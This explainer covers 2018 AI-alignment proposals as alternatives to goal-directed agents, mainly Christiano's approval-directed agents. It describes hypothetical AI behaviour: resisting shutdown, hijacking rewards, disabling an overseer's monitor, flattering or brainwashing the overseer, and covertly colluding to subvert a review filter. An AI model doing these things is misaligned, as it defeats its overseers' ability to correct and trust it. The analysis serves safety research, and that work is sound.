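# AI designs proposed in 2018 as alternatives to goal-directed agents

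## What goal-directed means and why alternatives were sought

A goal-directed AI system chooses its actions by searching for those that best achieve some outcome, so anyone who knows the outcome can predict a good deal of its behavior. Much early writing on the risks of advanced AI assumed that a machine far more intelligent than people would have to be goal-directed. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed this in a series of essays published in late 2018 and January 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He argued that a superintelligent system need not pursue goals, and that other designs might do the same work without them.

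*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* explained the term. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, published on 3 December 2018, disputed the mathematical case for assuming that future AI would be goal-directed. The next essay discussed whether people would build goal-directed systems anyway. On 7 January 2019, Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* listed three other models for future AI. The designs came mostly from other people. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had described systems that follow a person's judgment of each action, and Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a model in which many limited AI services replace one general agent.

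### Goals and the drives that come with them

Shah's introductory essay compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax. It takes the rules as input, works through the possible continuations assuming the opponent always finds the strongest reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The two programs play identically. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to almost anyone.

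On this account, a system is goal-directed if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. Shah admitted that he had no theory of what counts as a goal, though "human well-being" should count and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not. Searching over actions is a good sign of goal-directedness but not proof, since a program could search for actions by their first letter. An explicit goal is not necessary either, because people pursue goals even though their brains contain no fixed goal that they consult to choose each action. The definition therefore has an internal part, a search for actions that bring about an outcome, and an external part, behavior that can be predicted from that outcome. Several disputes over the alternative designs concern systems that satisfy only one of these parts.

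One worry about such systems is that they might resist being switched off. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch coffee, and the robot picks whichever plan makes the coffee most likely to arrive. A plan in which somebody switches the robot off scores badly because no coffee arrives, and a plan that includes blocking the switch scores better. The robot would guard its switch even if it had no fear of death. The particular goal hardly matters, since the ranking would be the same if the task involved stamps or tax returns instead.

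Convergent instrumental subgoals, also called instrumental drives, are aims that are useful for almost any final goal. They include staying switched on, gaining resources such as money and computing power, and keeping one's goal unchanged. A robot meant to fetch coffee, for example, will not fetch it if it lets its owner reprogram it to make tea. The standard statements of the idea are by Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Shah treated the pursuit of power as a consequence of goal-directedness, not part of its definition, but he thought it crucial to the argument for AI risk because a system would probably have to accumulate power and resources before it could cause a catastrophe.

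How much follows from the coffee example is still in dispute. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the idea using decision theory and found at least some truth in it. But it may have limited predictive use, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they give without knowing something about its final goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that moving from "self-preservation helps with many goals" to a catastrophic difficulty in shutting machines down requires strong further premises, which still need to be stated precisely and supported. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the leading arguments that AI systems would pursue such subgoals to a catastrophic extent. The coffee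 robot has a reason to guard its switch, but what it would do depends on its other options and how far ahead it can plan.

### From intelligence to danger

The coffee example starts with a machine that has a goal. The inference Shah attacked starts further back, with intelligence alone:

1. A superintelligent system will not make mistakes in its choices that people could spot and exploit.
2. A system that makes no such mistakes behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility.
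3. A maximizer of expected utility has a goal, and the instrumental drives come with it.
4. If the goal differs even slightly from what people want, the system will work against them.

The argument for the first step is that if people could notice the mistake, so could the system. The next step relies on the theory of expected utility. To maximize expected utility is to give every outcome a number, its utility, then average those numbers for each available action, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and take the action with the highest average. A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent whose choices do not fit this pattern will end up worse off by its own standards. For example, a diner might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and pay a cent for every swap to a topping he likes better. If he starts with mushrooms and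 is offered pineapple, onions and mushrooms in turn, he ends up with mushrooms again and is three cents poorer.

The diner follows a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. A later critique, *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem proves what the argument needs here. Shah didn't go that far. He accepted that a superintelligent system would look to people like a maximizer of expected utility. He also agreed that a system with a goal is dangerous if the goal is slightly wrong, because the best plan for that goal can be terrible by the standard of the right one. But he disputed the step between these two claims, from looking like a maximizer of expected utility to having a goal.

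Much research depended on that step. If mathematics determines every other feature of a superintelligent system, designers can influence only its utility function, so they must get it right. Shah had worked on this himself, trying to infer people's values from their behavior when their biases are unknown. The goal, called ambitious value learning, is a complete account of human values that a superintelligence could safely maximize. But even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not infer that person's values without assuming something about how values lead to behavior. For example, a man who loses to his daughter at chess may be playing badly or letting her win. By January 2019 Shah was pessimistic about the whole approach. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he attributed his earlier commitment to it to an assumption that writers on AI risk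 made everywhere but seldom stated, which made it hard to question.

### Shah's reply

Shah rejected the claim that intelligence by itself lets us infer that a system has goals, but he accepted that people are especially likely to build systems that have them.

Against the inference he offered a construction. Take any system whatever and write down its policy, meaning the action it takes after each possible history of the world. Then define a utility for taking action *a* after history *h*:

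U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system earns 1 at every step. Any other policy earns less, so the system maximizes U perfectly. (Where an episode can end early the definition needs a patch: after the first departure from the policy, utility stays at 0 for good. Otherwise a different policy might prolong the episode and collect more.)

The construction works for any behavior. A robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator will twitch, and it maximizes its own U. Nobody can exploit it, yet it will do nothing to protect its power supply. If it breaks down, U is simply a function that gives the highest score to breaking down at that time. By contrast, Shah agreed that a superintelligent robot that tries to maximize its future twitching would be a threat, possibly by acquiring resources. Both robots maximize expected utility,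 so knowing that a system does this isn't enough to tell whether it has instrumental drives.

U ranks whole histories, including actions, whereas the goal of fetching coffee concerns the state of the world at some moment, namely whether there is coffee on the desk. If a system's utility depends only on such states, the theory puts tighter limits on how it will behave. But coherence arguments don't help explain why its utility would depend only on such states, because they start with an agent that already has preferences and work out how it should act on them. A system may have no preferences and act as it does simply because somebody programmed it to.

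The logical point has held up fairly well. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that coherence is consistent with any behavior. A forum reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still creates pressure toward goal-directed behavior.

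Shah still did not think goal-directed AI was unlikely. People have goals and want machines that help with them. Pursuing a goal is also one of the few known ways for a machine to do better than its teachers. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that human experts had not thought of. And reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, explicitly aims to maximize reward. Shah doubted that reinforcement learning as it then existed would produce long-term planners, because the agents he knew mostly repeated what had worked before and coped badly with anything new. He later came to think this more likely, and also that powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed.

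The reason for expecting superintelligent systems to have goals affects which safety work is possible. If mathematics shows that every such system must have a goal, the only safety work left is to get the goal right. If people would build goal-directed systems because they are efficient, someone could offer an equally useful system without a goal. Shah sketched an intermediate design in which a person decides each morning what the system should do and the system plans only until evening. He added that very powerful optimization over even a single day was probably unsafe.

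### Three models, and a family of older ones

The January list has three entries. A *goal-conditioned policy with common sense* takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them as a sensible person would, so it does not stop people from giving it a new instruction. A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off, and helps them do so. Shah deferred to Christiano for the details of corrigibility. *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS, is Drexler's model of general intelligence as a collection of services, each with a bounded task.

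Shah observed that each of the three designs has a version that maximizes a single goal. Engineers could build the common-sense assistant, for instance, to maximize "following orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge crazy." He did not want those versions, because they bring back the problem of what happens when the goal is slightly off. He hoped for a system whose good properties belong to the way it reasons, so that there is no utility function to get wrong. He did not claim to know how to build one, only that "we don't know enough yet to reject the possibility." That claim is modest and hard to refute, but critics can still ask of every design whether engineers would end up with the single-goal version. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the essay, was about equally pessimistic about systems with goals and systems without.

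Three more designs belong to the story although they are not on the January list. Christiano had already grouped them, in a short essay on Arbital, a wiki for AI alignment and mathematics, under the name *act-based agents*:

- approval-directed agents, which take the action their user would most approve of;
- imitation learners, which copy what a person would do or would tell them to do;
- narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer, judged by the user's preferences in a limited domain or by intermediate aims.

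Act-based agents all work from a user's short-term preferences about actions. Christiano thought this made them tolerant of error, because a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of an action that kills the user, would not take such an action themselves, and do not want the system to take it. A system with a roughly correct understanding of its user will ask what to do and avoid manipulation, and the user can then improve that understanding. The drawback is that such a system has no more foresight than the user. Christiano also acknowledged that he was not entirely clear on the key difference between act-based agents and traditional rational agents.

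Shah drew on these designs but did not fully adopt them. He called approval-directed agents a big influence on his views, used imitation learning as an example of an agent without a goal, and opened his next chapter with narrow value learning.

### Where a goal could hide

Whether such systems really lack goals came up at once in the discussion under the January essay. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximize a person's utility function while learning what that function is from the person's behavior. Shah replied that a system optimizing a known, definite utility function is clearly goal-directed, while one that maximizes no simple utility function is not. He found the answer unclear for a system that is uncertain about the utility function it optimizes and learns it from people, because a goal drives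 the system's actions but the goal comes from somebody else. He put imitation learning in the same unclear category.

Byrnes illustrated the difficulty by comparing a machine that wants to help its overseer with one that wants to make a racing car go fast. The first must study the overseer's tastes and how she responds to things, much as the second must study the engine and the tires. He thought the two projects were much alike, except that helping the overseer doesn't seem to produce the troublesome subgoals. Shah basically agreed. In a later comment on his introductory essay, he said he would no longer call an agent that pursues other people's goals "not goal-directed," though he still thought the distinction was important. The important question for safety is then whether the instrumental drives appear, not whether the agent is called goal-directed.

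Shah sorts systems by what they maximize. When examining a particular design, it also helps to ask where in it a goal could be located. None of the authors above lists the possible places, but their arguments and those of their critics point to four.

One is how the system decides. An approval-directed agent compares possible actions and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. This is a search guided by a measure of goodness, which Shah at first treated as sufficient for goal-directedness. He changed the sentence that said so after a reader pointed out that it covered approval-directed agents.

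A system could also acquire a goal from the person or data it copies. Someone who pursues a goal adapts to surprises, so a machine that predicts her well in unfamiliar situations may have to do something like her planning.

Designers choose the training objective, but nobody writes the resulting network by hand. The network may be an inner optimizer, a model that searches for ways to reach its own objective, which is close to but different from the training objective. A network can also have inclinations without being an inner optimizer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, illustrated this in December 2025 with a model that favors a closing bracket after every opening bracket, which is a kind of motivation but not a long-term goal.

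Finally, a goal can lie in a combination of systems, even if no single system contains it. Suppose one service makes plans that cover an hour, and another carries them out and leaves instructions for the next hour. Each service stops when it finishes its task, but the instructions pass from hour to hour, so together the services could follow a plan that runs for years.

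## Approval-directed agents: choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

Christiano began writing about approval-directed agents in a series of blog posts in 2014, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains the idea with two characters, a person named Hugh and an AI system named Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it follows the same procedure:

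1. For each available action, estimate the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length.
2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh is the overseer. Write V(a) for the rating he would give action *a* after long thought. Arthur takes the action that maximizes

E[V(a)],

where E stands for the average over everything Arthur is unsure about, including Hugh's opinion. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action that maximizes the expected utility of the outcome,

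E[U(outcome) | a],

where U is its utility function.

Both formulas describe a search for the highest number, but a goal-directed agent predicts what each action will lead to and scores the result, while Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate the action. Christiano wanted Hugh to give the higher rating to the action he expects to turn out better, but a consequence that Hugh would miss even after long thought has no effect on what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur is playing chess and finds a queen sacrifice that wins in thirty moves, but Hugh would still think it was a blunder after hours of study. Arthur would play a different move, even though a program built to win would sacrifice the queen.

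Hugh doesn't have to rate each action because the rating is hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and still have time for other things. Arthur also doesn't need a copy of Hugh's mind. A reader of *Recent AI safety work*, a LessWrong post, asked how Arthur differed from an upload of Hugh and was told that an approval-directed agent does not simulate a person. Christiano thought that even a fairly weak system could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

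### Three ways to define approval

A computer needs a usable definition of V(a). Christiano considered three, assuming each time that somebody had already built the difficult part of the AI.

An approval-directed agent is easiest to build with a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. The designers ask the system how Hugh, the overseer, would rate action *a* on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program evaluates each action this way and takes the one with the highest expected rating. If the designers want a wiser overseer than Hugh, they describe one in the question.

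Giving Hugh a few hours to reflect is a compromise. More reflection should make him a better judge, but Christiano worried that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide he was living in a simulation. Hugh's answer after a few hours at his desk is closer to ordinary life and easier to predict.

A system at the other extreme can judge only exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x," so its designers must write down Hugh and his process of reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched definitions of this kind. He was hesitant about them but found it promising that any progress was possible in such a hard case.

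Christiano's third definition uses labelled examples. At time T, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted value of approval_T(a) and then records what its sensors show. Hugh can rate any action at any time step, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur uses the ratings to adjust its predictions. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and did not want to use it where the stakes were high. But it is the closest of the three to ordinary machine learning. About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he preferred learning approval from examples because people could build such a system with existing methods.

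One danger of learning from examples is that Arthur may work out that its ratings are just numbers somebody types in. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, shows what could follow. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* describes AIXI as an optimal agent for maximizing a reward signal from its environment. Because AIXI plans ahead to maximize its reward, it has a reason to take over the keyboard used to enter its rewards and give itself the highest ones from then on. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, AIXI would eventually hijack its reward in this way, so nobody can make it solve arbitrary tasks.

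Arthur would also learn that approval means whatever Hugh types later. Christiano claimed that Arthur would still not try to manipulate what Hugh types. Arthur compares actions by their predicted ratings, and it doesn't favor an action for raising Hugh's ratings in general.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Suppose Hugh would rate a useful action 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, but flattery improves his mood, which adds 0.2 to any rating he gives. If he rates each action after Arthur has taken it, flattery gets 0.8 and the useful action 0.7. Trained on those ratings, Arthur learns to flatter, even if he optimizes only the current step. With decoupled approval, Arthur takes one action and asks Hugh to rate another, which he picks independently. If Arthur flatters Hugh, the extra 0.2 now goes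 to whichever action Hugh is asked to rate. On average, this raises the ratings of both actions equally, so the useful action stays ahead by 0.1.

This works even if Hugh doesn't notice the flattery. But the proof holds only if he knows the environment well enough to rate actions accurately and the tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. It wouldn't apply if Arthur could make Hugh overrate one particular action.

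### Why Arthur leaves the monitor alone

The design is meant to avoid instrumental drives by having the agent, Arthur, choose each action by the approval for that action alone, not by total approval over time. Suppose the overseer, Hugh, checks Arthur's work with a monitor and rates each step 0.8. He would rate disabling the monitor only 0.1, but without it he would miss some small faults and rate each of the next ten steps 1.0. An agent that maximized total approval would disable the monitor, because that would earn 10.1 over the eleven steps instead of 8.8. Arthur would keep working, because 0.8 is the higher rating for the current step.

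| Action now | This step | Next ten steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.8 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Disable the monitor | 0.1 | 10 × 1.0 = 10.0 | 10.1 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards disables the monitor, because doing so gives a total of 10.1 instead of 8.8. If the agent maximizes present approval instead, it does the task, which scores 0.8 now, while sabotage scores 0.1. Sabotage lowers the immediate score by 0.7 and raises the score at every later step by 0.2, so it is the better choice for any agent that counts at least four later steps without discounting them.

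Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, express the same difference in the notation of reinforcement learning. Ordinary training looks for behavior that maximizes

r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full, as in the right-hand column of the table. If γ is 0, only the first term is left and the agent is myopic.

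A myopic agent with ordinary rewards would do badly at any task whose reward comes late. For instance, it would never lay the foundations of a house if the reward came only when the house was finished. MONA therefore adds the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects to the immediate reward. In Christiano's design, Hugh's rating already includes such an estimate. Hugh can see that a house needs foundations, so he rates laying them highly and Arthur does it.

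Hugh must not base his rating on how things turned out. If he waited ten steps and then judged Arthur's decision to disable the monitor by how smoothly the work seemed to have gone, Arthur would again have a reason to disable it. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval based on outcomes, which could bring back multi-step reward hacking in their experiments. They also prove that an agent trained with their method has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it may still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

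The same reasoning applies to being switched off. Christiano imagined an agent that has strong instructions to turn off but calculates that it could serve its users better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the user would rate that action highest. He applied the same test to an example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine considers taking apart its user's brain to learn what he wants. Arthur would expect Hugh to rate that action low. Arthur also has no general reason to preserve its own way of making decisions, because it will stop being approval-directed if Hugh would approve of the change.

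All this depends on Hugh's ratings. Arthur will guard the off switch or buy up computing power if Hugh would rate those actions highly. But the design removes the reason that almost any final goal would give Arthur to do these things.

### How Hugh should use the scale

If Arthur knew exactly how Hugh would rate each action, Hugh could give 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, and Arthur would just follow instructions. But Arthur usually has to guess the ratings, and then this method can go badly wrong.

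In Christiano's example, the agent, Arthur, can drive across a bridge or take a detour. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the other. Crossing is best unless the bridge would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the detour, and Arthur drives onto the bridge. A needless detour and a fall into the river both score 0, so the ratings don't reflect how much worse the fall would be.

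Hugh can fix this by making his ratings reflect how good or bad each result is. Say he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for the detour and 0 for a collapse:

- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.999

Arthur now takes the detour. If the bridge had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse, crossing would score 0.9999 and Arthur would cross, which seems reasonable.

Another remedy is for Hugh to rate a decision by how sensible it was given what Arthur knew. He would then rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that both would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it was considering.

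The repaired ratings look much like a utility function, because Hugh has to decide how much worse a collapse is than a late arrival. So people still have to judge outcomes under approval direction, but they can do it for one bridge at a time, when the decision comes up.

### Testing the claimed advantages

Christiano argued that approval direction avoids lock-in, meaning early design choices that nobody can later undo. He worried that a system with the wrong goal might never correct it, and that the same could happen with less obvious choices, such as its starting probabilities, its theory of rational decision, or its attitude toward infinite quantities. In his example, the agent Arthur can change any of these, or even replace its overseer, Hugh, if Hugh would approve. Arthur will also look for flaws in its own design if Hugh wants it to.

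This flexibility still depends on how the designers first define the overseer. If they define Hugh badly, Arthur will use the bad definition to decide whether to accept a better one. Christiano considered a worse case, in which the designers accidentally specify some other intelligent overseer. That overseer would have a reason to approve of whatever looks acceptable to the real Hugh, who would otherwise notice the mistake and fix it. Christiano thought this was unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh would probably not describe another mind as capable as his. That seems right for most accidents, though he allowed that learning from examples was particularly likely to cause trouble.

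He also expected approval-directed agents to fail mildly. If the overseer is apathetic and only glances at actions before rating them, the agent works carelessly and people soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem.

On Arbital, Christiano reported Yudkowsky's objection to this optimism. A system that predicts people's judgments might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, with a notion of utility slightly different from theirs. It could then kill its users because that action scored highest. Christiano was unconvinced, since a person would find this prediction comically bad. He argued that the objection depends on how hard it is for a machine to recognize that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

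In the same discussion, Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, raised a stronger objection. Actions close to what people normally do may well be safe even if the system's model of approval is slightly wrong, but searching for the highest-rated action can lead the system far from such actions. Suppose Arthur compares a million actions and predicts Hugh's rating correctly for all but one, a disastrous action that it wrongly expects him to rate 1. If every other action scores less, Arthur will pick the disastrous one. Hugh's apathy is a mild case because it lowers the quality of all his ratings. One large error can do more harm, and the more actions Arthur searches, the more likely it is to find one.

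The third advantage is that the overseer needs to know less. Christiano argued that Hugh could rate an action knowing only what the AI system knows, whereas to score an outcome properly, he might have to evaluate a future that lasts billions of years and contains societies as strange to him as his own would be to the first farmers.

He illustrated this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose Arthur's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. If Hugh has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long, he will also prefer box A. If Hugh can tell where the diamond is, Arthur sees a 70% chance that Hugh will name box A, so Arthur again picks A. Either way, predicting Hugh's opinion works just as well as predicting where the diamond is. Hugh therefore doesn't need unlimited reflection, and people can carry out the process with real overseers and use the results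 as training data.

But the argument fails if Hugh knows less than Arthur. If Arthur has seen the diamond go into box B, and Hugh would still say A after all his thinking, Arthur picks A. Bringing Hugh up to Arthur's level of knowledge may be very hard, and Christiano thought one of the key questions for the whole field was whether AI assistants can help people understand everything their AI systems understand.

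### The weaker of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of each decision. If Arthur is much better than Hugh at chess, it cannot use much of its skill.

Top players first took AlphaGo's surprising move for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that no human overseer could have predicted how strong it was. An agent that depends on an overseer's foresight avoids harmful strategies that people don't understand, but it also misses brilliant ones like this move. In 2025 they advised against training the systems of the day with their method, because those systems did not yet pose enough risk to justify the loss.

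Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that keeping decisions with humans becomes increasingly uncompetitive as AI systems grow more capable. A company that insisted on understanding every decision could lose business to one that didn't.

Still, the limit is looser than it first appears, because it applies to each decision separately. Instead of rating a chess program's move, Hugh could rate the small steps in its search for that move, such as the decision to reexamine a line of play. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions a second and each reflects long thought by a hypothetical Hugh, the whole system can play far better than the real Hugh does.

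The agent may then make moves too subtle for Hugh to follow. Christiano described this as an advantage. But Hugh would have approved only the steps, and Christiano's argument that Hugh would also like the result assumes that Hugh's judgments are coherent. Human judgments often aren't, so the design may lose some of the safety that came from Hugh understanding each action.

### Strengthening overseer and agent together

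The other way around the limit is to make Hugh more capable as Arthur improves. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* starts from the idea that a weak overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than himself. That agent can then help supervise a slightly smarter one, and the process can repeat until the agents' abilities are limited by technology rather than by the overseer.

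In practice, Hugh can ask another instance of Arthur for help when he rates a proposed action. He also rates that instance's actions, and can consult a further instance to do so. The designers ask Hugh to rate a random sample of proposed actions and train a model on his answers, so they don't need to build this whole chain in advance. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, but as it learns, the two together become a better overseer and produce the later training data.

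Hugh can be less capable than the system he oversees, as long as he stays within what Christiano called striking distance. Christiano thought this might allow a person several days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. It also helps that checking work is often easier than doing it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that people are bad at finding bugs in code, but if a language model points to a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

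In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano described a version that he thought people could program right away. It has two learning programs, A and B. A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. The rest of the time, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, the system takes the action and B scores 0. If B does, a human operator gives A a score for the proposal and B a score for the challenge, each either 1 or −1. The system then drops the proposed action, and A proposes another.

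The operator can use more agents of the same kind to look for faults in the proposal, and B checks every action these agents take. Both programs learn to choose as though the operator would score them, so a few reviews can guide many actions. Because review comes before the action, a dangerous proposal can get a bad score without being carried out.

Christiano would consider approval-directed agents a success if they could do anything other AI could do, without using many more resources and in a way the operator would be happy with. For example, if someone could train a system to design a rocket because a rocket was the best way to get more paperclips, an approval-directed agent should be able to design the same rocket without unwelcome side effects.

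He admitted that his version would fall short of the best existing systems in most domains. It needs AI that is nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them, but it is much easier to train a drone by how well it flies than to train a system that can tell an operator why a particular motor command was right. The operator, with AI help, must also be able to judge the explanations as well as the assistants could. He knew of no research on the bootstrapping this would require.

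The system must also not learn to subvert the review, for example by proposing an action whose mere description distorts the operator's judgment. An earlier version of the proposal guarded against this with a slightly less intelligent program, C, that filtered the output of A and B before the operator saw it. Christiano removed C after realizing that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, in which case its lower intelligence would guarantee nothing. He wrote that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come."

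## Whether approval-directed agents have goals inside them

An approval-directed agent, Arthur, takes whichever action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate highest. This removes one common reason for an agent to resist being shut down. But Arthur still has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it may acquire a goal in doing so. Its search for the highest-rated action could also find one that misleads Hugh. And if developers train Arthur instead of programming it by hand, the resulting agent may pursue approval as an end in itself.

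### Goals used to make predictions

Suppose Arthur has to predict how Hugh, an engineer, would rate a bridge design. Arthur might run a long stress calculation because the result would improve its prediction. It would then be choosing a step for its consequences, as a goal-directed system does. A system that aims to predict well also has a reason to seek more computing power. Christiano raised this problem himself in 2014.

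His answer was to apply the same rule to Arthur's internal decisions. Arthur runs the stress calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. Hugh would probably approve of an hour's computing and disapprove of taking over a nearby data center to get a more precise answer, so Arthur would do only the first.

Christiano thought applying the rule to Arthur's internal steps as well might even be safer than applying it only to outward actions. Hugh will sometimes rate a bad action highly because he has misunderstood it. If Arthur just maximizes the rating, it will take any such action it finds. If Arthur also needs approval for the steps of its search, it has no reason to look for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh wouldn't approve of that search.

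A reader of the essay suspected that this only moves the mistakes down a level. The reader has a point, since Hugh can misjudge a step in a search as well as an action, though Hugh may judge small steps more reliably. That is plausible for a step like "repeat the stress calculation" but much less so for a change to a few million numbers in a neural network.

The answer also raises the problem of a regress. Arthur has to compute whether Hugh would approve of a step, and that computation has steps of its own. If each of these needed Hugh's approval too, Arthur would never get started. Christiano replied that the rule stops applying at the lowest level. A program copies a number from one place in memory to another because that is its next instruction. Goal-directed programs work this way too. A chess program copies the number without first calculating whether copying it will help it win.

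Rules of thumb fall between the single instruction and the bridge. People choose or train them because they tend to produce results the user approves of. Christiano gave an example from his own programming, a function that used a simple rule to pick one of two methods for the next step of an optimization. The rule worked only moderately well. He could instead have labeled some cases with the method he would use and trained a model to predict his choice. He admitted that examples of what a particular user approves of are generally far scarcer than examples of what leads to what.

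On Arbital, he compared two standards for Arthur's internal decisions. Write *a* for the action Arthur finally takes, V(a) for the rating Hugh would give it, and *i* for a decision Arthur makes along the way. Arthur could choose *i* in either of two ways:

- so that the final action gets the highest V(a);
- so that the decision itself gets the highest Vᵢ(i), the rating Hugh would give to that internal step.

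Christiano preferred judging each step by its own rating. Under the other standard, Arthur's parts do pursue the goal of a highly rated final action, but he didn't think this was dangerous. If one part uses a faulty decision theory, any harmful action it leads to will have a low V(a), so the fault matters only if it causes irreversible trouble while Arthur is still deciding on a single action. His best candidate for such trouble was a strange form of extortion, which he didn't take very seriously. Somebody could run many copies of Arthur's memory manager in settings that reward it for forgetting a crucial fact, so that the real one forgets it too.

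Christiano thought a more practical obstacle was that the best algorithms might be hard to analyze under either standard. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each internal number contributed to the final result and adjusts it. That contribution is a crude guide to what Hugh would think of each step. Designers who want every step to earn its own approval may therefore end up with a network whose parts are all adjusted to raise the rating of the final action. He still thought the most important open question about his design was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior inside it.

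### Actions that fool the overseer

When Christiano reposted his 2014 essay in November 2018, one reader pointed to the step where the program goes through every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating, and asked whether the proposal wasn't meant to avoid that kind of procedure.

A reader imagined an unlimited computer and a scan of Hugh that is accurate to the atom. For every possible action, the computer runs a copy of Hugh, shows it a detailed description of the action, and has it set a dial to show how much it approves. These predictions of Hugh's approval are perfect, but some of the descriptions will brainwash the copy into turning the dial all the way up, and the search for the most approved action will pick one of those.

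A defender of the design replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes actions, which is why Christiano wanted to strengthen the overseer along with the agent. The defender added that the damage is done when Hugh reads the description, and that carrying out the action need not do any harm. A program that searches over single actions also won't find a long sequence of actions that together win Hugh over. But the defender conceded that a search that goes far enough will find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if the process proposing them is stupid.

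The distinction between reading and doing helps less when a real Hugh supplies the ratings, because training then favors actions whose descriptions distort his judgment. Christiano saw the same danger in his review scheme with two programs. He reported on Arbital that some researchers thought this danger ruled out the approach.

Another reader worried that Arthur could change its overseer if Hugh approved, a feature Christiano had counted as an advantage. A manipulator would have to fool Hugh repeatedly to influence every decision Arthur makes, but only once to become the new overseer. The reader suggested forbidding any change of overseer unless an outside party agrees, then noticed that the manipulator could manipulate the outside party too. A complete ban would prevent this, but it would also make any early mistake in defining the overseer permanent.

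In a discussion with Shah, Wei Dai objected more generally that approval direction seemed a lot riskier to him than simple forms of imitation learning. Like Carey, he worried about a search guided by an imperfect estimate of approval, and he added that the approval itself may be mistaken even if the system predicts it correctly.

Suppose one possible action in 100,000 has a description that would fool Hugh. If Hugh thinks of ten options himself, he has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. A program that searches a million options will find about ten and rank them near the top, because Hugh overrates them. An imitation learner that predicts Hugh accurately will rarely take one of these actions, because Hugh would rarely think of it.

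Shah asked whether the same problem also affected imitation. If a person's approval is unsafe in some cases, his behavior may be unsafe too, and the imitation learner would copy it. Dai answered that a person may not optimize hard enough to leave the range where his approval is reliable, or may only think of options within that range. Dai also found an old comment in which Christiano said the only reason to prefer approval direction was that imitating a person's behavior might be harder than solving the task another way.

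Dai's objection therefore concerns how widely the agent searches. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting the agent to fewer actions, or to actions that a person might propose, but they then lose some of the unusual solutions that would make approval direction more useful than imitation.

### Training an agent that wants approval

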